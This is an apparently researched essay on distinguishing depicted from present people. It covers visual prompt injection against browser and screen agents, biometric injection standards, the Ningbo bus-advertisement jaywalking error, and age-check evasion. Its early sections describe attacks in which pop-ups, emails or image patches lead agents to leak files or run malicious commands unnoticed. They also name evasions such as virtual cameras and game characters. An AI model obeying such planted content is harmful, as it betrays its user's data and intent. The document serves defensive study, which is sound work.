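In a prompt injection, someone plants text or imagery that an AI system then treats as an instruction. The injection is "visual" when the planted content appears on the screen. Prompt injection matters more for agents than for chatbots because a browser agent clicks and types inside the user's own browser (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

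Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added pop-ups to two standard test environments. Most people would have recognised and ignored them, but the agents clicked on them 86 per cent of the time on average, and their task success rate fell by 47 per cent. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not help, nor did labelling the pop-ups as advertisements.

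In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured whether agents finished the attacker's task, since a click alone may do no harm. They built working replicas of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email inbox, with 306 test cases. In each case, the user asked for something ordinary, such as buying the cheapest glasses, and a pop-up, email or chat message contained a harmful instruction, such as sending out a private file. Three language models judged the outcome by majority vote, which matched human judgements of completion 95 per cent of the time.

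The eight agents were either computer agents, which could open files and run commands, or browser agents, which could only use web pages. The table gives the share of planted tasks that four of the eight completed.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messaging | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
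| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the computer agents' lower rates to protections that Anthropic builds into that framework. This may explain the results on the shopping and news sites, but not why Sonnet 3.7 did better on messages in the browser. The two kinds of agent also faced different cases, and their messaging results cover only about 23 cases in total.

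Adding a warning to the agents' instructions lowered the rates for some combinations of model and site and raised them for others. The user's task made a much clearer difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task 96.67 per cent of the time when it had to reply to emails, a job in which sending a message fits naturally, but 16.67 per cent of the time when it only had to summarise them.

Attackers can steer an agent without readable words. *MIP against Agent* (2025) studies malicious image patches, which are small areas of an image optimised to steer a model. Attacking an agent this way is harder than attacking a model on its own, because the attacker does not control the agent's other components. In *AgentHijack* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues placed such patches on web pages they controlled and followed the effects from the screenshot to the executed command, using five openly available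 models. In some successful attacks, the agent ran the malicious command and then finished the user's task, so the user would have seen nothing wrong.

Two unrelated papers from 2026 are both called *MIRAGE*. In the one on web agents, *MIRAGE* (2026), the attacker can change only one bounded image area of a trusted page. An advertisement is such an area, so an ordinary portrait in an advertising slot could in principle carry the attack. The other, *MIRAGE* (2026), tested five phone agents on ten apps with planted user content, and every agent was vulnerable. How realistic the planted content looked did not predict whether it worked, so a filter for crude fakes would miss many successful attacks. The test covered one screenshot and one action at a time, so it does not show whether an agent would have corrected itself at the next step.

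The hardest published test may be AdaptiveVPI, from *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Its pop-ups look like real website notices, such as a security check or an expired session, and contain no harmful request. Only the destination behind the button is malicious, and it is in the page's code but not visible in the screenshot. The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three kinds of harm to make 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to revise each page using the responses of the defence under test.

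The attacks succeeded 91.87 per cent of the time against agents that received only screenshots (averaged over 10 defences) and 91.99 per cent against agents that also received a list of the page's elements (averaged over 11). The defences were detectors that examine the page, guards that check each proposed action, and changes to the agent's instructions. Successes included the agent requesting a file or typing anything into a fake sign-in form, which a careless person might also do. Still, a defence that receives only the screenshot cannot determine where a button leads, however well trained it is, so it also needs the button's destination address.

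### Injection rates in the laboratories' own reports

The companies that make these models now publish their own figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers agents that control a screen and agents that use a browser. For screen control, an automated attacker trained on the test cases had 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios. For the browser, professional attackers prepared 110 scenarios, testing them on an older model, and each attack ran ten times. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

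| Model | Screen control | Screen control, with injection probes | Browser | Browser, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 2.64 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.09 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25 | 1.46 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50 | 1.93 | 6.04 | 0.09 |

The probes inspect incoming content for planted instructions. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. On the screen-control test, the probes removed only about a quarter of the successful attacks on Fable 5, compared with three quarters in a similar test of coding agents. The probes may find planted instructions more easily in text than in a picture of a screen.

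The 0.07 per cent is two successes in 2,800 attempts, but those attempts covered only 14 scenarios, and the two successes came from different ones. An attacker who could choose the scenario and keep trying would therefore have succeeded in one scenario in seven. By the Rule of 3, zero successes in 110 browser scenarios is compatible with a weakness in up to 2.7 per cent of similar scenarios. Those attacks were also not adapted to the newer models, which made them less likely to succeed.

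Progress during 2026 was nevertheless large. According to VentureBeat, 17.8 per cent of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded in a screen-control test without safeguards, and 78.6 per cent of attackers succeeded within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so in some scenarios every attempt must have failed. The 78.6 per cent matches 11 in 14, which suggests that the test again had 14 scenarios, though the attacker may have changed.

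Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, tested several companies' models with 1,804 attacks that had worked well across models. Anthropic reports that attacks broke Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 1.0 per cent of cases overall and 4.1 per cent of screen-control cases. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest overall rate, 9.2 per cent, and most had rates between 24 and 53 per cent.

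OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for the previous model, so the rate of successful attacks fell about eighteenfold. The figures combine attacks through screen control with those through emails, files and other routes, and OpenAI used the same family of automated attackers to train and test the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages count attempts in a test environment and do not give the probability of a real breach.

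The figures for Anthropic are already one version behind. Claude Fable 5.2 has its own system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The gap between roughly 92 per cent and 0.07 per cent arises partly because the attackers have different goals. The laboratories' attackers try to make agents do things the user clearly did not want, such as leaking data. AdaptiveVPI's attackers only need the agent to click, and perhaps type, in response to an ordinary-looking notice. The agents, defences and attackers differ too. A company choosing an agent should look for a test that resembles the attack it fears, and multiply the success rate by the number of sessions likely to encounter such an attack. If agents encountered a planted image in 100,000 sessions and it worked 0.07 per cent of the time, they would obey it in about 70 sessions.

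### Orders from pictured people

The attacks in VPI-Bench and AdaptiveVPI were written requests in pop-ups, emails and chat messages. Neither benchmark tested whether an order works better when it seems to come from a pictured manager, colleague or user, and the other experiments don't answer this either. This gap matters because people use faces and job titles to judge whether to comply. The email test suggests that a manager's picture would be most effective when the agent is already doing office work.

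A tester could show an agent the same order in five ways: as plain text, beside a stranger's photograph, beside the manager's photograph, as a caption on a recording of the manager, and as a caption on a live call with her. The last two use captions because a screenshot has no sound. If the agent obeys more often with the stranger's photograph than with plain text, any face makes it more likely to obey. If it obeys still more often with the manager's photograph, it also responds to apparent authority. If it obeys at different rates for the recording and the live call, it responds to signs of liveness.

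The agent should decline in all five versions, so reporting only how often agents obey planted orders would favour an agent that never does anything. The tester therefore also needs versions in which the user has told the agent to follow the manager's requests. In these versions, refusing the genuine manager corresponds to a present-as-depicted error, and obeying a recording of her corresponds to a depicted-as-present error.

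### Evidence that helps on a screen

Software that looks for flaws in prints and displays is useless for telling a live caller from a picture of a person in a screenshot. A screenshot copies pixels straight from the computer's memory, so neither a genuine call window nor a fake one has a paper edge, glare or moiré. When such flaws do appear, for instance in an uploaded phone photo of a monitor, they are evidence of how the picture was made, not of which program is displaying it. Depth doesn't help because every figure lies on the same flat screen. Movement is poor evidence too, since people in a video advertisement move as naturally as a caller.

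The useful evidence is what the computer knew before it took the screenshot. The operating system could give the agent a map of the windows, and the browser could add the source of each part of the page. For the worker buying a ticket, the map might look like this:

| Region | Program that drew it | Who supplied it | How the agent should treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address bar | Browser | The browser itself | Interface |
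| Train times | Browser | Rail company | Content for the user's task |
| Smiling woman | Browser | Advertising company | Content to ignore |
| Manager's message | Chat program | The manager's account | Information, not orders |
| Face on the call | Call program | A remote caller's account | A stream from that account, with the person unconfirmed |

With this map, the perfect copy of a call window no longer works. It would appear as an image that a web page supplied.

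Page structure is a limited guide to what a page does, because whoever writes the page also writes its labels, and a button marked "Sign in" can lead anywhere. In AdaptiveVPI, browser agents that received each element's number, role and label, but not its destination, were no safer than agents that had only screenshots. The map must also show more than which service supplied a region, because a messaging service supplies both the manager's messages and a stranger's. The *MIRAGE* paper on phone agents recommends defences that use each app's information about which parts of its screen users can fill.

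A model can know the source of a piece of text and still obey it, so developers also try to separate content from instructions. Asking the model to do this has worked badly in the published tests. Training it on large numbers of attacks has worked better, judging by the drop in OpenAI's figures. But OpenAI describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*.

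A separate guard program adds a useful second layer by comparing each proposed action with what the user asked for. If the user asked for a train booking, an attempt to email the customer list would stand out, however convincing the pictured manager was. Cao and colleagues recommend such a guard, along with operating system limits on what agents may do to files. These checks can be narrow. OpenAI describes one that stops an agent from leaking a user's data through the web address it opens, and notes that it does not make the page's content trustworthy.

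For payments, passwords and anything else that can't be undone, the agent should ask a person to confirm through a channel that the screen's contents cannot imitate. A notification on the user's phone is better than a dialogue box on the same screen, because a web page can draw a fake dialogue box. If the request appears to come from a manager, someone should call the manager at the number in the company directory, not the one in the message.

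Whether an agent should ask its user before acting depends on the stakes. If a check takes £2 worth of somebody's time and a fraudulent payment would cost £5,000, the check is worth making whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.04 per cent (2 ÷ 5,000). An agent that asked before every click would take up far more of its user's time, and the user would soon approve everything without reading it.

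### Video calls and remote identity checks

On a live call, a correct map of the windows may not be enough to tell who is speaking. The video comes from somebody's account, but that person may be using a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a webcam and that can supply any video. ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* lists virtual cameras and smartphone emulators, programs that imitate a phone, as common ways of bypassing the sensor. People also use virtual cameras honestly, for example to change their background, so detecting one does not prove fraud.

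In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup, joined a video conference with what seemed to be senior colleagues. The other participants were deepfakes, and the employee transferred about 200 million Hong Kong dollars. The fraud didn't depend on a fault in the employee's camera, so a test for photographs held up to a camera would not have helped, but calling one of the colleagues on a known number probably would have.

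A screen agent that attends meetings has the same problem, and the rule about authority protects it better than judging whether a caller's face is real. It can note what a caller asks for and pass the request to its user. If it is allowed to act on callers' requests, it should verify their identity by how they logged in and through a second channel. Asking a caller to turn their head is not enough, because a live deepfake can reproduce the movement.

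In remote identity checks, the bank or government office also has to rely on images from a device that belongs to the person it is checking. An attacker can modify the app, run it on an emulator or replace the video on its way to the server. NHIMG's *CEN/TS 18099 exposes the biometric injection validation gap* points out that a product can pass a presentation attack detection (PAD) test and still accept video delivered in these ways.

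Operators can look for signs of an emulator or a virtual camera, check that the app is unmodified, and make unpredictable requests that a prepared video cannot meet. It is stronger to have the phone's secure hardware sign each image as the camera takes it, so that the server can reject anything unsigned. Signing doesn't prove that a person was present, since somebody could point the phone at a screen. But the attacker then has to show the fake to the camera, where moiré, glare and flatness can help expose it.

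### Standards for injection attacks

CEN, the European standards committee, published the first specification for testing these defences, CEN/TS 18099 *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in November 2024. It defines the attacks, describes how they reach common biometric systems, and gives guidance on detecting them and planning a test. The Swedish standards body's catalogue entry, SIS's *Detektering av attack med biometrisk datainjektion* (2026), lists a 2026 edition as in force.

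The specification distinguishes the injection method, such as a virtual camera, from the injection instrument, which is the false material it delivers, such as a deepfake. A defence can target either. A check that blocks virtual cameras stops every deepfake delivered through one, including kinds that nobody has made yet. Software that recognises deepfakes can work however they are delivered, but its developers have to keep up with each new generator.

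| | Holding something up to the lens | Feeding data in after the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Test document | ISO/IEC 30107-3 | CEN/TS 18099 |
| What the tester attacks | A working camera | The path from the camera to the software |
| What the tester varies | The attack species, such as matt prints | The injection method and the material it delivers |
| Evidence that can reveal the attack | Surface, depth, movement | The device, the source of the video, signs of synthesis |
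| Are honest users part of the test? | Yes | Yes |

The current edition of SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) does not cover testing for presentation attacks, although a vendor may use presentation attack detection (PAD) software as part of its defence. It also excludes evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure hardware. A vendor that relies on signed images therefore needs both a PAD test and a separate security evaluation to show that nobody can forge the signatures.

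Error rates are less informative for injection methods than for prints and masks. A matt photograph may succeed on one try and fail on the next because the light changed, but a virtual camera that the software fails to detect will usually succeed every time until the vendor updates its product. Three hundred blocked attempts with one injection method are therefore closer to one observation than to 300, and a buyer learns more from how many different methods the laboratory tried and how much effort it spent on each.

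ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard for detecting biometric injection attacks, is being developed. AFNOR, the French standards body, proposed it in ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), and members approved the project that December. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that the project started from the European specification. Because injection is partly a computer security problem, ISO gave the work to a joint group from its information security and biometrics committees. The group had a first working draft by April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

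By July 2026 the standard was still in development, and CEN/TS 18099 was the only such specification in operation, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The European Association for Biometrics (EAB) described discussions about a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would recognise. A shared list would let buyers compare products tested by different laboratories, but it would also give vendors a fixed set of attacks to prepare for. A good laboratory would therefore need to add methods of its own.

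CEN/TS 18099 covers systems that enrol people or verify who they are. An ordinary video meeting does neither, so a call program can accept a deepfake from a virtual camera, and a screen agent can follow instructions from the deepfake, without failing any test in the specification.

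## Using the distinction in automated enforcement

A city has time to check a camera image before it punishes anyone. In Ningbo, China, a public screen displayed an accusation before such a check, and members of the public pointed out that the accused person was a picture on the side of a bus.

### The Ningbo bus

Shenzhen began using face recognition against jaywalkers in April 2017, and other Chinese cities, including Jinan and Suqian, soon followed, according to *Chinese Cities Are Shaming Jaywalkers With Facial Recognition Software* (Lai, 2017). The systems compare the faces of people who cross on red with a database and show offenders on a large roadside screen, along with their partly hidden names, identity numbers and addresses. Ningbo said it had identified 7,800 offenders at six junctions by June 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus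 ad for jaywalker*.

On Wednesday 21 November 2018, a bus drove through a junction with an advertisement on its side for Gree Electric, China's biggest maker of air conditioners. The advertisement pictured the company's chair, Dong Mingzhu. Mashable's *Chinese facial recognition system catches jaywalker, turns out to be a bus* (2018) places the junction at Jiangxia Bridge East. According to Shen, in *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"*, the facial recognition system's screen showed Dong's face with text saying that she had just crossed on red. Engadget (2018) adds that the screen displayed a government identity number and gave her surname as "Ju".

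People shared photographs of the screen on Weibo, a social network, and The Telegraph's *Chinese businesswoman accused of jaywalking* (2018) reports that they quickly spotted the mistake. Ningbo's traffic police admitted the error the same day and deleted the record. According to Li's *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*, Gree thanked the police for their hard work and asked the public to obey traffic rules. None of these reports mentions a fine.

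It is much less clear what the police repaired. Tang (2018) and Shen report that the police had already upgraded the system, while Li reports that they would. The Telegraph translates the aim as "to reduce the false recognition rate", which could mean better matching without a test for pictures. Engadget could not tell what the police might have done about this specific problem.

The wrong surname may mean there was another victim. Biometric Update infers that the system mistook Dong for somebody else. If so, the identity number belonged to a person called Ju, who was neither at the junction nor pictured on the bus, and who got much less attention than Dong, a famous executive. A faulty database entry could also explain the name.

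The reports do not describe the software, but it apparently either lacked a check for a body standing on the road or had one that failed, since it accepted a face without one. Requiring feet on the crossing would have excluded most bus panels, though not a full-length picture. Liveness detection like that used in phones is hard to apply here. When Miller (2018) raised the case in *Chinese Facial Recognition System Confuses Bus Ad For Jaywalker*, on a trade forum for security cameras, John Honovich replied that such detection is "pretty hard to do" when cameras capture faces over a large area.

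The system needed to separate identity from presence at the matching stage. A match score measures how closely an image resembles a particular person's face, not whether that person was in the street, so even the strictest match threshold could not have excluded a good portrait of Dong.

The traffic rule offered the simplest protection, but checking only whether a face is on the crossing during a red pedestrian light makes things worse. A bus usually drives over a crossing when its own light is green and the pedestrian light is red, so nearly every advertisement on a bus going straight through meets that condition. Checking the direction of movement would have separated pedestrians from advertisements, since pedestrians walk along the crossing from kerb to kerb and buses drive across it. This check also works when a bus is crawling in traffic, and it excludes passengers looking out of the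 windows, who are present but not jaywalking.

Then the system published the result. Even with every earlier check missing, an officer who saw the whole frame would have seen a bus.

Systems of this general kind are still in use. A Human Rights Watch photograph shows a jaywalker screen in Nanjing in July 2019, eight months after the Ningbo error. In Shanghai, Fengxian police are paying to maintain a system in 2026 that captures violations by pedestrians and cyclists, although their tender does not mention public screens. The Shanghai traffic police's requirements document (*用户需求书*) for a 2026 upgrade includes plans for AI that identifies traffic violations automatically.

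### How often the flags would be wrong

As an invented example, suppose that 40 people cross a junction on red in one day and the system correctly flags 38 of them (95 per cent). On the same day, 100 faces in advertisements pass while pedestrians have a red light, and the system can match all of them to somebody.

| | No check for depictions | A check that lets 5 per cent of depictions through |
|---|---|---|
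| Real offenders flagged | 38 | 38 |
| Advertisement faces flagged | 100 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 72 per cent | 12 per cent |

The figure of 40 offenders is realistic. Biometric Update cites a count of 14,000 jaywalkers at one Shenzhen junction over ten months, or about 46 a day, though Mashable gives nearly the same total for six months. The figure of 100 advertisement faces is a guess, and a junction on several bus routes could have far more.

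In general, with A advertisement faces, a share q that gets past the check, R real offenders and a share h of them caught:

share of flags that are wrong = (A × q) ÷ (A × q + R × h)

To bring the share of wrong flags below 1 per cent in this example, the check would have to let through no more than about 1 depiction in 260. The share also rises when fewer people cross on red. If the screen deterred people and only 10 a day crossed on red, the same check, letting through 5 per cent of depictions, would leave 34 per cent of flags wrong, because just as many buses would pass.

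In practice, the check would also mistake some pedestrians for pictures. If it dismissed 5 per cent of the 38 offenders, about two more a day would escape and the share of wrong flags would hardly change. That is acceptable when the penalty is a jaywalking fine.

The example understates the problem by spreading the errors evenly. The 100 faces might come from 20 advertising campaigns that each pass five times. A check that fails on a particular poster tends to fail on it every time, so a 5 per cent failure rate may mean that it catches every pass from 19 campaigns and none from the twentieth. The person pictured in the twentieth would then receive all five wrong flags each day, or 150 a month at that junction alone. She would also be flagged at any other junctions on the buses' routes that use the same software. A penalty scheme that treats repeat offenders more severely would make this worse.

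Repeated flags make it easy to find pictures that a system has mistaken for people who are present. Software can look for the same face with the same expression in several flags, or for one person at two junctions 4 kilometres apart within three minutes, which would mean travelling at 80 kilometres an hour. The operator should then block that picture rather than the face, because blocking the face would also stop the system from ever flagging the real person, a permanent present-as-depicted error.

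Printed portraits may also match a database better than pedestrians do, because the face is evenly lit and the subject looks into the lens, as is probably true of the identity photograph in the database. A pedestrian may be wearing a hat and looking down at a phone. A large portrait also gives the camera more detail. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a distance of 25 metres, a real person's eyes are about 5 pixels apart, while those in a portrait printed at four times life size are about 20 pixels apart. A post on the video surveillance site IPVM ridiculed a manufacturer's video for showing a high-quality face taken from a camera more than 30 feet up. Nobody seems to have compared posters and pedestrians on an actual street camera, but if this reasoning is right, a stricter match threshold would remove real offenders before it removed advertisements.

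The system can also accuse the wrong person when someone shown in an advertisement is not in the database. Suppose the database holds 10 million people and the matcher wrongly links two different faces once in 100 million comparisons. A single search with a stranger's face then has about a 9.5 per cent chance of returning somebody's name. With 100 such faces a day and no check for depictions, the system would wrongly accuse nine or ten people a day because they resemble someone in an advertisement.

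### Printed patterns and carpool dummies

Enforcement cameras can also mistake a printed pattern for an object. In 2021 a motorist in Surrey received a penalty notice for driving in a bus lane in Bath. The photograph showed a woman on foot whose top bore the word "KNITTER". A bag strap crossed the lettering, and the camera had read it as his number plate, KN19 TER. There was no car in the lane, so anyone who checked the photograph could have dismissed the notice. Cameras that look for seat belts could make the same mistake, because a shirt with a diagonal black stripe looks like a belt from above.

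In all these cases the depiction harms somebody who had no part in it. In carpool lanes, though, the driver can benefit from the deception. These lanes admit only cars with at least two or three occupants, so someone driving alone may seat a dummy in the car to pass as a carpool. In January 2020 an Arizona state trooper stopped a man who was driving with a fake skeleton, wearing a hat, as his passenger.

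Depth measurements cannot distinguish a mannequin from a person, so the software has to use infrared reflectance, warmth or movement. However, glass blocks most of the heat that a thermal camera would measure, and a real passenger may be asleep and barely moving. A camera that only counts human shapes will count the dummy as a passenger, and the road authority will lose one toll or fine. Mistaking a real passenger for a dummy is worse, because it penalizes an honest driver.

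Suppose that 10,000 cars a day use the carpool lane with two visible occupants, and that in 100 of them the passenger is a dummy. The software recognises 90 per cent of dummies and mistakes 1 per cent of real passengers for dummies. It therefore flags 90 cheats and 99 honest drivers, so 52 per cent of the drivers it flags are innocent. Rejecting more figures as pictures was the remedy in the jaywalking example, but here it would lead to more false accusations, so operators need to retune a depiction check for each kind of enforcement.

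### Pictures and game characters at age checks

Such checks are now used most widely on the internet. Since July 2025, British law has required services that allow pornography and some other harmful material to use "highly effective" age checks. Many use facial age estimation, in which software judges a person's age from a selfie. Anyone can pass if the software accepts a picture of an adult in place of their own face.

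The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, counted over 69 million completed age checks at 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Services offered facial age estimation more often than any other method.

The best-known evasion appeared within days of the duties taking effect. PetaPixel's *People Are Using a Video Game Photo Mode* (2025) described people using a character from Death Stranding 2, and Ofcom relays a report that the trick worked on the checks used by Reddit and Discord. A game's photo mode lets the player pose a character and change its expression, so the player can satisfy some requests that a printed photograph cannot. If the user films the screen with the phone, this is an ordinary replay attack. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents the vendors,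 told Ofcom that such attacks usually succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened its safeguards. Its members have an interest in blaming the configuration, but good presentation attack detection (PAD) should stop a game character shown on a monitor.

Before the duties began, the vendor Yoti criticised Ofcom for not requiring liveness detection alongside facial age estimation, Biometric Update reported in January 2025. There was still no firm requirement when Ofcom later surveyed services. Of the 29 that used facial age estimation, 25 cited liveness detection, two used video selfies, which Ofcom counts as a form of liveness detection, and two were only exploring it. Ofcom now tells services that use face estimation or photo ID matching to put liveness detection in place. Its review also found that few services had systematically tested how well their systems worked once deployed,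 so the 25 may differ widely in how many pictures they accept as live people.

Other safeguards do not make up for a weak PAD check. Just under two-thirds of the services using facial age estimation set a "challenge age", most often 21, so that a 17-year-old who looks slightly older still fails, but a picture of a 40-year-old would pass. Limiting attempts helps more, since each retry gives a child another chance to get a picture through. Only three services described retry limits to Ofcom, though eleven remove a method after repeated failures. Most services do not routinely repeat the check, so a child who passes once may keep access for as long as the account exists.

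Nobody knows how common these attacks are. In one Ofcom survey, 16 per cent of children aged 13 to 17 said they knew how to get round the checks and 5 per cent said they had done so in the past year. Children may under-report this, and the figures also cover borrowed credit cards and adults' accounts. If a child's older brother takes the selfie for them, he is present, so a perfect PAD system would rightly accept him. Only a later check that the account's user is still the same person could detect the substitution.

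Some adults fail the checks and need a way to appeal. If presentation attack detection wrongly rejected 1 per cent of honest users, it would turn away 10,000 in every million of them. Many services have no full appeals process, and only six gave Ofcom figures on how many appeals they upheld. Without those figures, a service has little idea whether its safeguards are stopping children or adults in poor lighting.

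An age check can fail before a system has to tell a depicted person from one who is present. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since 10 December 2025. *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that testers who had helped to design the country's age-check regime opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16. Nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof, so a child could get past them by typing a false birthday, without needing a picture of anybody.

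After Australia's social media ban for children, the country's regulator found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but 81.5 per cent had still used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 2026). In June the prime minister conceded that the ban was too easy to avoid, according to South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026). None of this measures how well face checks resist pictures, so it should not be cited as evidence that they fail.

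Britain plans its own social media ban for under-16s, which the government expects to take effect in spring 2027. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published in October, backs facial age estimation, photo ID, banking checks and digital ID (Telecompaper, *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*). Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026) reports that many adults will also have to verify their age. Photo ID checks need PAD as much as facial age estimation does, because a child could hold up a parent's photograph along with the parent's passport.

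### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act deals most directly with systems like Ningbo's. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time face recognition in public places to enforce criminal law, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes. Enforcing jaywalking rules is not one of them. Where a country treats jaywalking as an administrative matter, the ban may not apply, but data protection law still restricts the use of face data.

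For the remote identification systems that remain legal, Article 14 of the Act forbids the operator to act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Countries can exempt police, border and asylum authorities by law if they consider this requirement disproportionate. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the requirement applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date for these systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check which version is in force.

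This rule has a gap for depicted people, since it requires the two people to verify the *identification*. Two officers who each compared a crop of the bus advertisement with Dong's identity photograph could honestly confirm that the face was hers. Their agreement would add almost nothing, because neither image could show where she was. The rule would protect her only if the operator also had them confirm that she was physically there.

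The requirement also leaves out most of the other systems in this section. It covers only remote biometric identification, so it does not apply to cameras that read number plates, count passengers or look for seat belts, or to checks that users take part in to prove who they are.

Data protection law applies more widely. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. Where the law allows such decisions, it generally has to provide safeguards, such as a right to human intervention and to contest the result. A parallel directive sets similar limits for police. In December 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. A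 system may therefore still fall under the rule even if an officer approves every flag within a second or two. Britain loosened its version in 2026, but still counts a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement.

Chinese law has also tightened since the Ningbo case. Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, in its version in force since July 2021, requires authorities to review camera records and bars them from using unreviewed ones as evidence for a penalty. Article 44 requires them to tell people the facts and reasons before penalizing them. *行政处罚告知公告* (2025), a public notice from the Xiamen traffic police to drivers recorded by cameras, gives them seven days to object, and the police must re-examine the case if they do. Anyone who misses the deadline loses the right to object, which is hard on a person who was never at the scene and has no reason to look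 for the notice. Displaying that person as an offender on a roadside screen would also cause harm before the seven days ended.

Requiring human review by law does not guarantee that the review will be careful. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) describes officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, who detained a couple at gunpoint, with their six-week-old baby alone in the car, because a camera had misread their number plate. The officers were the humans in the loop, but they acted before comparing the plate with the alert.

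### A procedure for reviewing flags

The camera should store the face and a few seconds of the whole scene from before and after each flag. The frames need to show the figure's feet, the traffic signal and any vehicle nearby. *行政复议决定书* (2024), a Guangzhou Municipal People's Government decision on an administrative appeal, describes a driver who contested a 200-yuan fine and six penalty points because his footage did not show the arrow signal, although footage of other drivers at the same spot did. The record should also include the software version, the thresholds and the scores. For remote identification, the AI Act separately requires logs of the database searched, the image that produced the match and the people who verified it.

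The review screen should first show the video without any name and ask "Is this person physically on the crossing?", then "Did they cross on red?", and only if both answers are yes ask whose face it is. If the screen opens with a face beside a matching identity photograph, the reviewer will naturally start by checking whether the two are alike. The second reviewer should not see the first one's answers.

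Because a wrongful accusation does far more harm than one missed fine, the reviewer doesn't need proof that a figure is a picture. Doubt is enough. The operator should discard a flag when:

- no frame shows the figure's body supported by the road
- the figure moves with a vehicle, or its posture never changes
- the same picture of a face has appeared in an earlier flag
- the frames leave out the signal or the act itself
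- the age, sex or name in the matched record does not fit the person in the scene
- the two reviewers disagree

A match should not be shown on a screen, added to a penalty record or sent to an employer until the system has finished checking that the person was present. Any notice should include an image of the full scene, since a person who was elsewhere can often quickly spot the bus that carried their picture.

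The review and the automatic check support each other. In the earlier example, a check that let through 5 per cent of depictions left five wrong flags a day. If a reviewer missed 5 per cent of those, one wrongful accusation would go out about every four days. A second reviewer whose mistakes were independent of the first's would reduce that to one every 80 days. Without the automatic check, a single reviewer would send out five wrongful accusations a day. Reviewers also tire, and at one minute per flag the check cuts the daily work from 138 minutes to 43.

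An operator can measure how often its reviewers miss a depiction by mixing known advertisement images into their queue. If the reviewers catch all of about 300 different advertisements, the Rule of 3 puts their miss rate below 1 per cent.

Each depicted-as-present error needs its own log entry, including those that a reviewer caught. An operator that records only the errors that reached the public will think that its software is better than it is. The table shows an entry for the Ningbo case, filled in from the press reports:

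| What to record | Ningbo, 21 November 2018 |
|---|---|
| Kind of depiction | Portrait in an advertisement on a moving bus |
| Place | Jiangxia Bridge East junction |
| Name that the system gave | "Ju" |
| How far the error got | Public display, with a record of a violation |
| Who found it | Members of the public |
| Remedy | Record deleted; unspecified upgrade |
| Match score and threshold | Not published |
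| Other flags from the same campaign | Not published |

The last two rows matter most for preventing a repeat. The score would show whether a higher threshold could have helped, and a search for the same advertisement would show whether other buses carrying it had already triggered flags at other junctions in the city. The log should keep the picture of the advertisement for later tests, but the operator should delete images of passers-by and any wrongly matched identity once the case is closed, because the person called Ju has no reason to be in the log.

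To calculate a depicted-as-present rate from the log, the operator also has to count the depictions that the software did not flag. Labelling a full year of street video is impractical, but staff can mark every pictured face in a few randomly chosen hours each month. If they find 400 advertisement faces and the software flagged 20 of them, the rate is 5 per cent. They should repeat the count whenever a new advertising campaign starts, since a single new poster can change the result.
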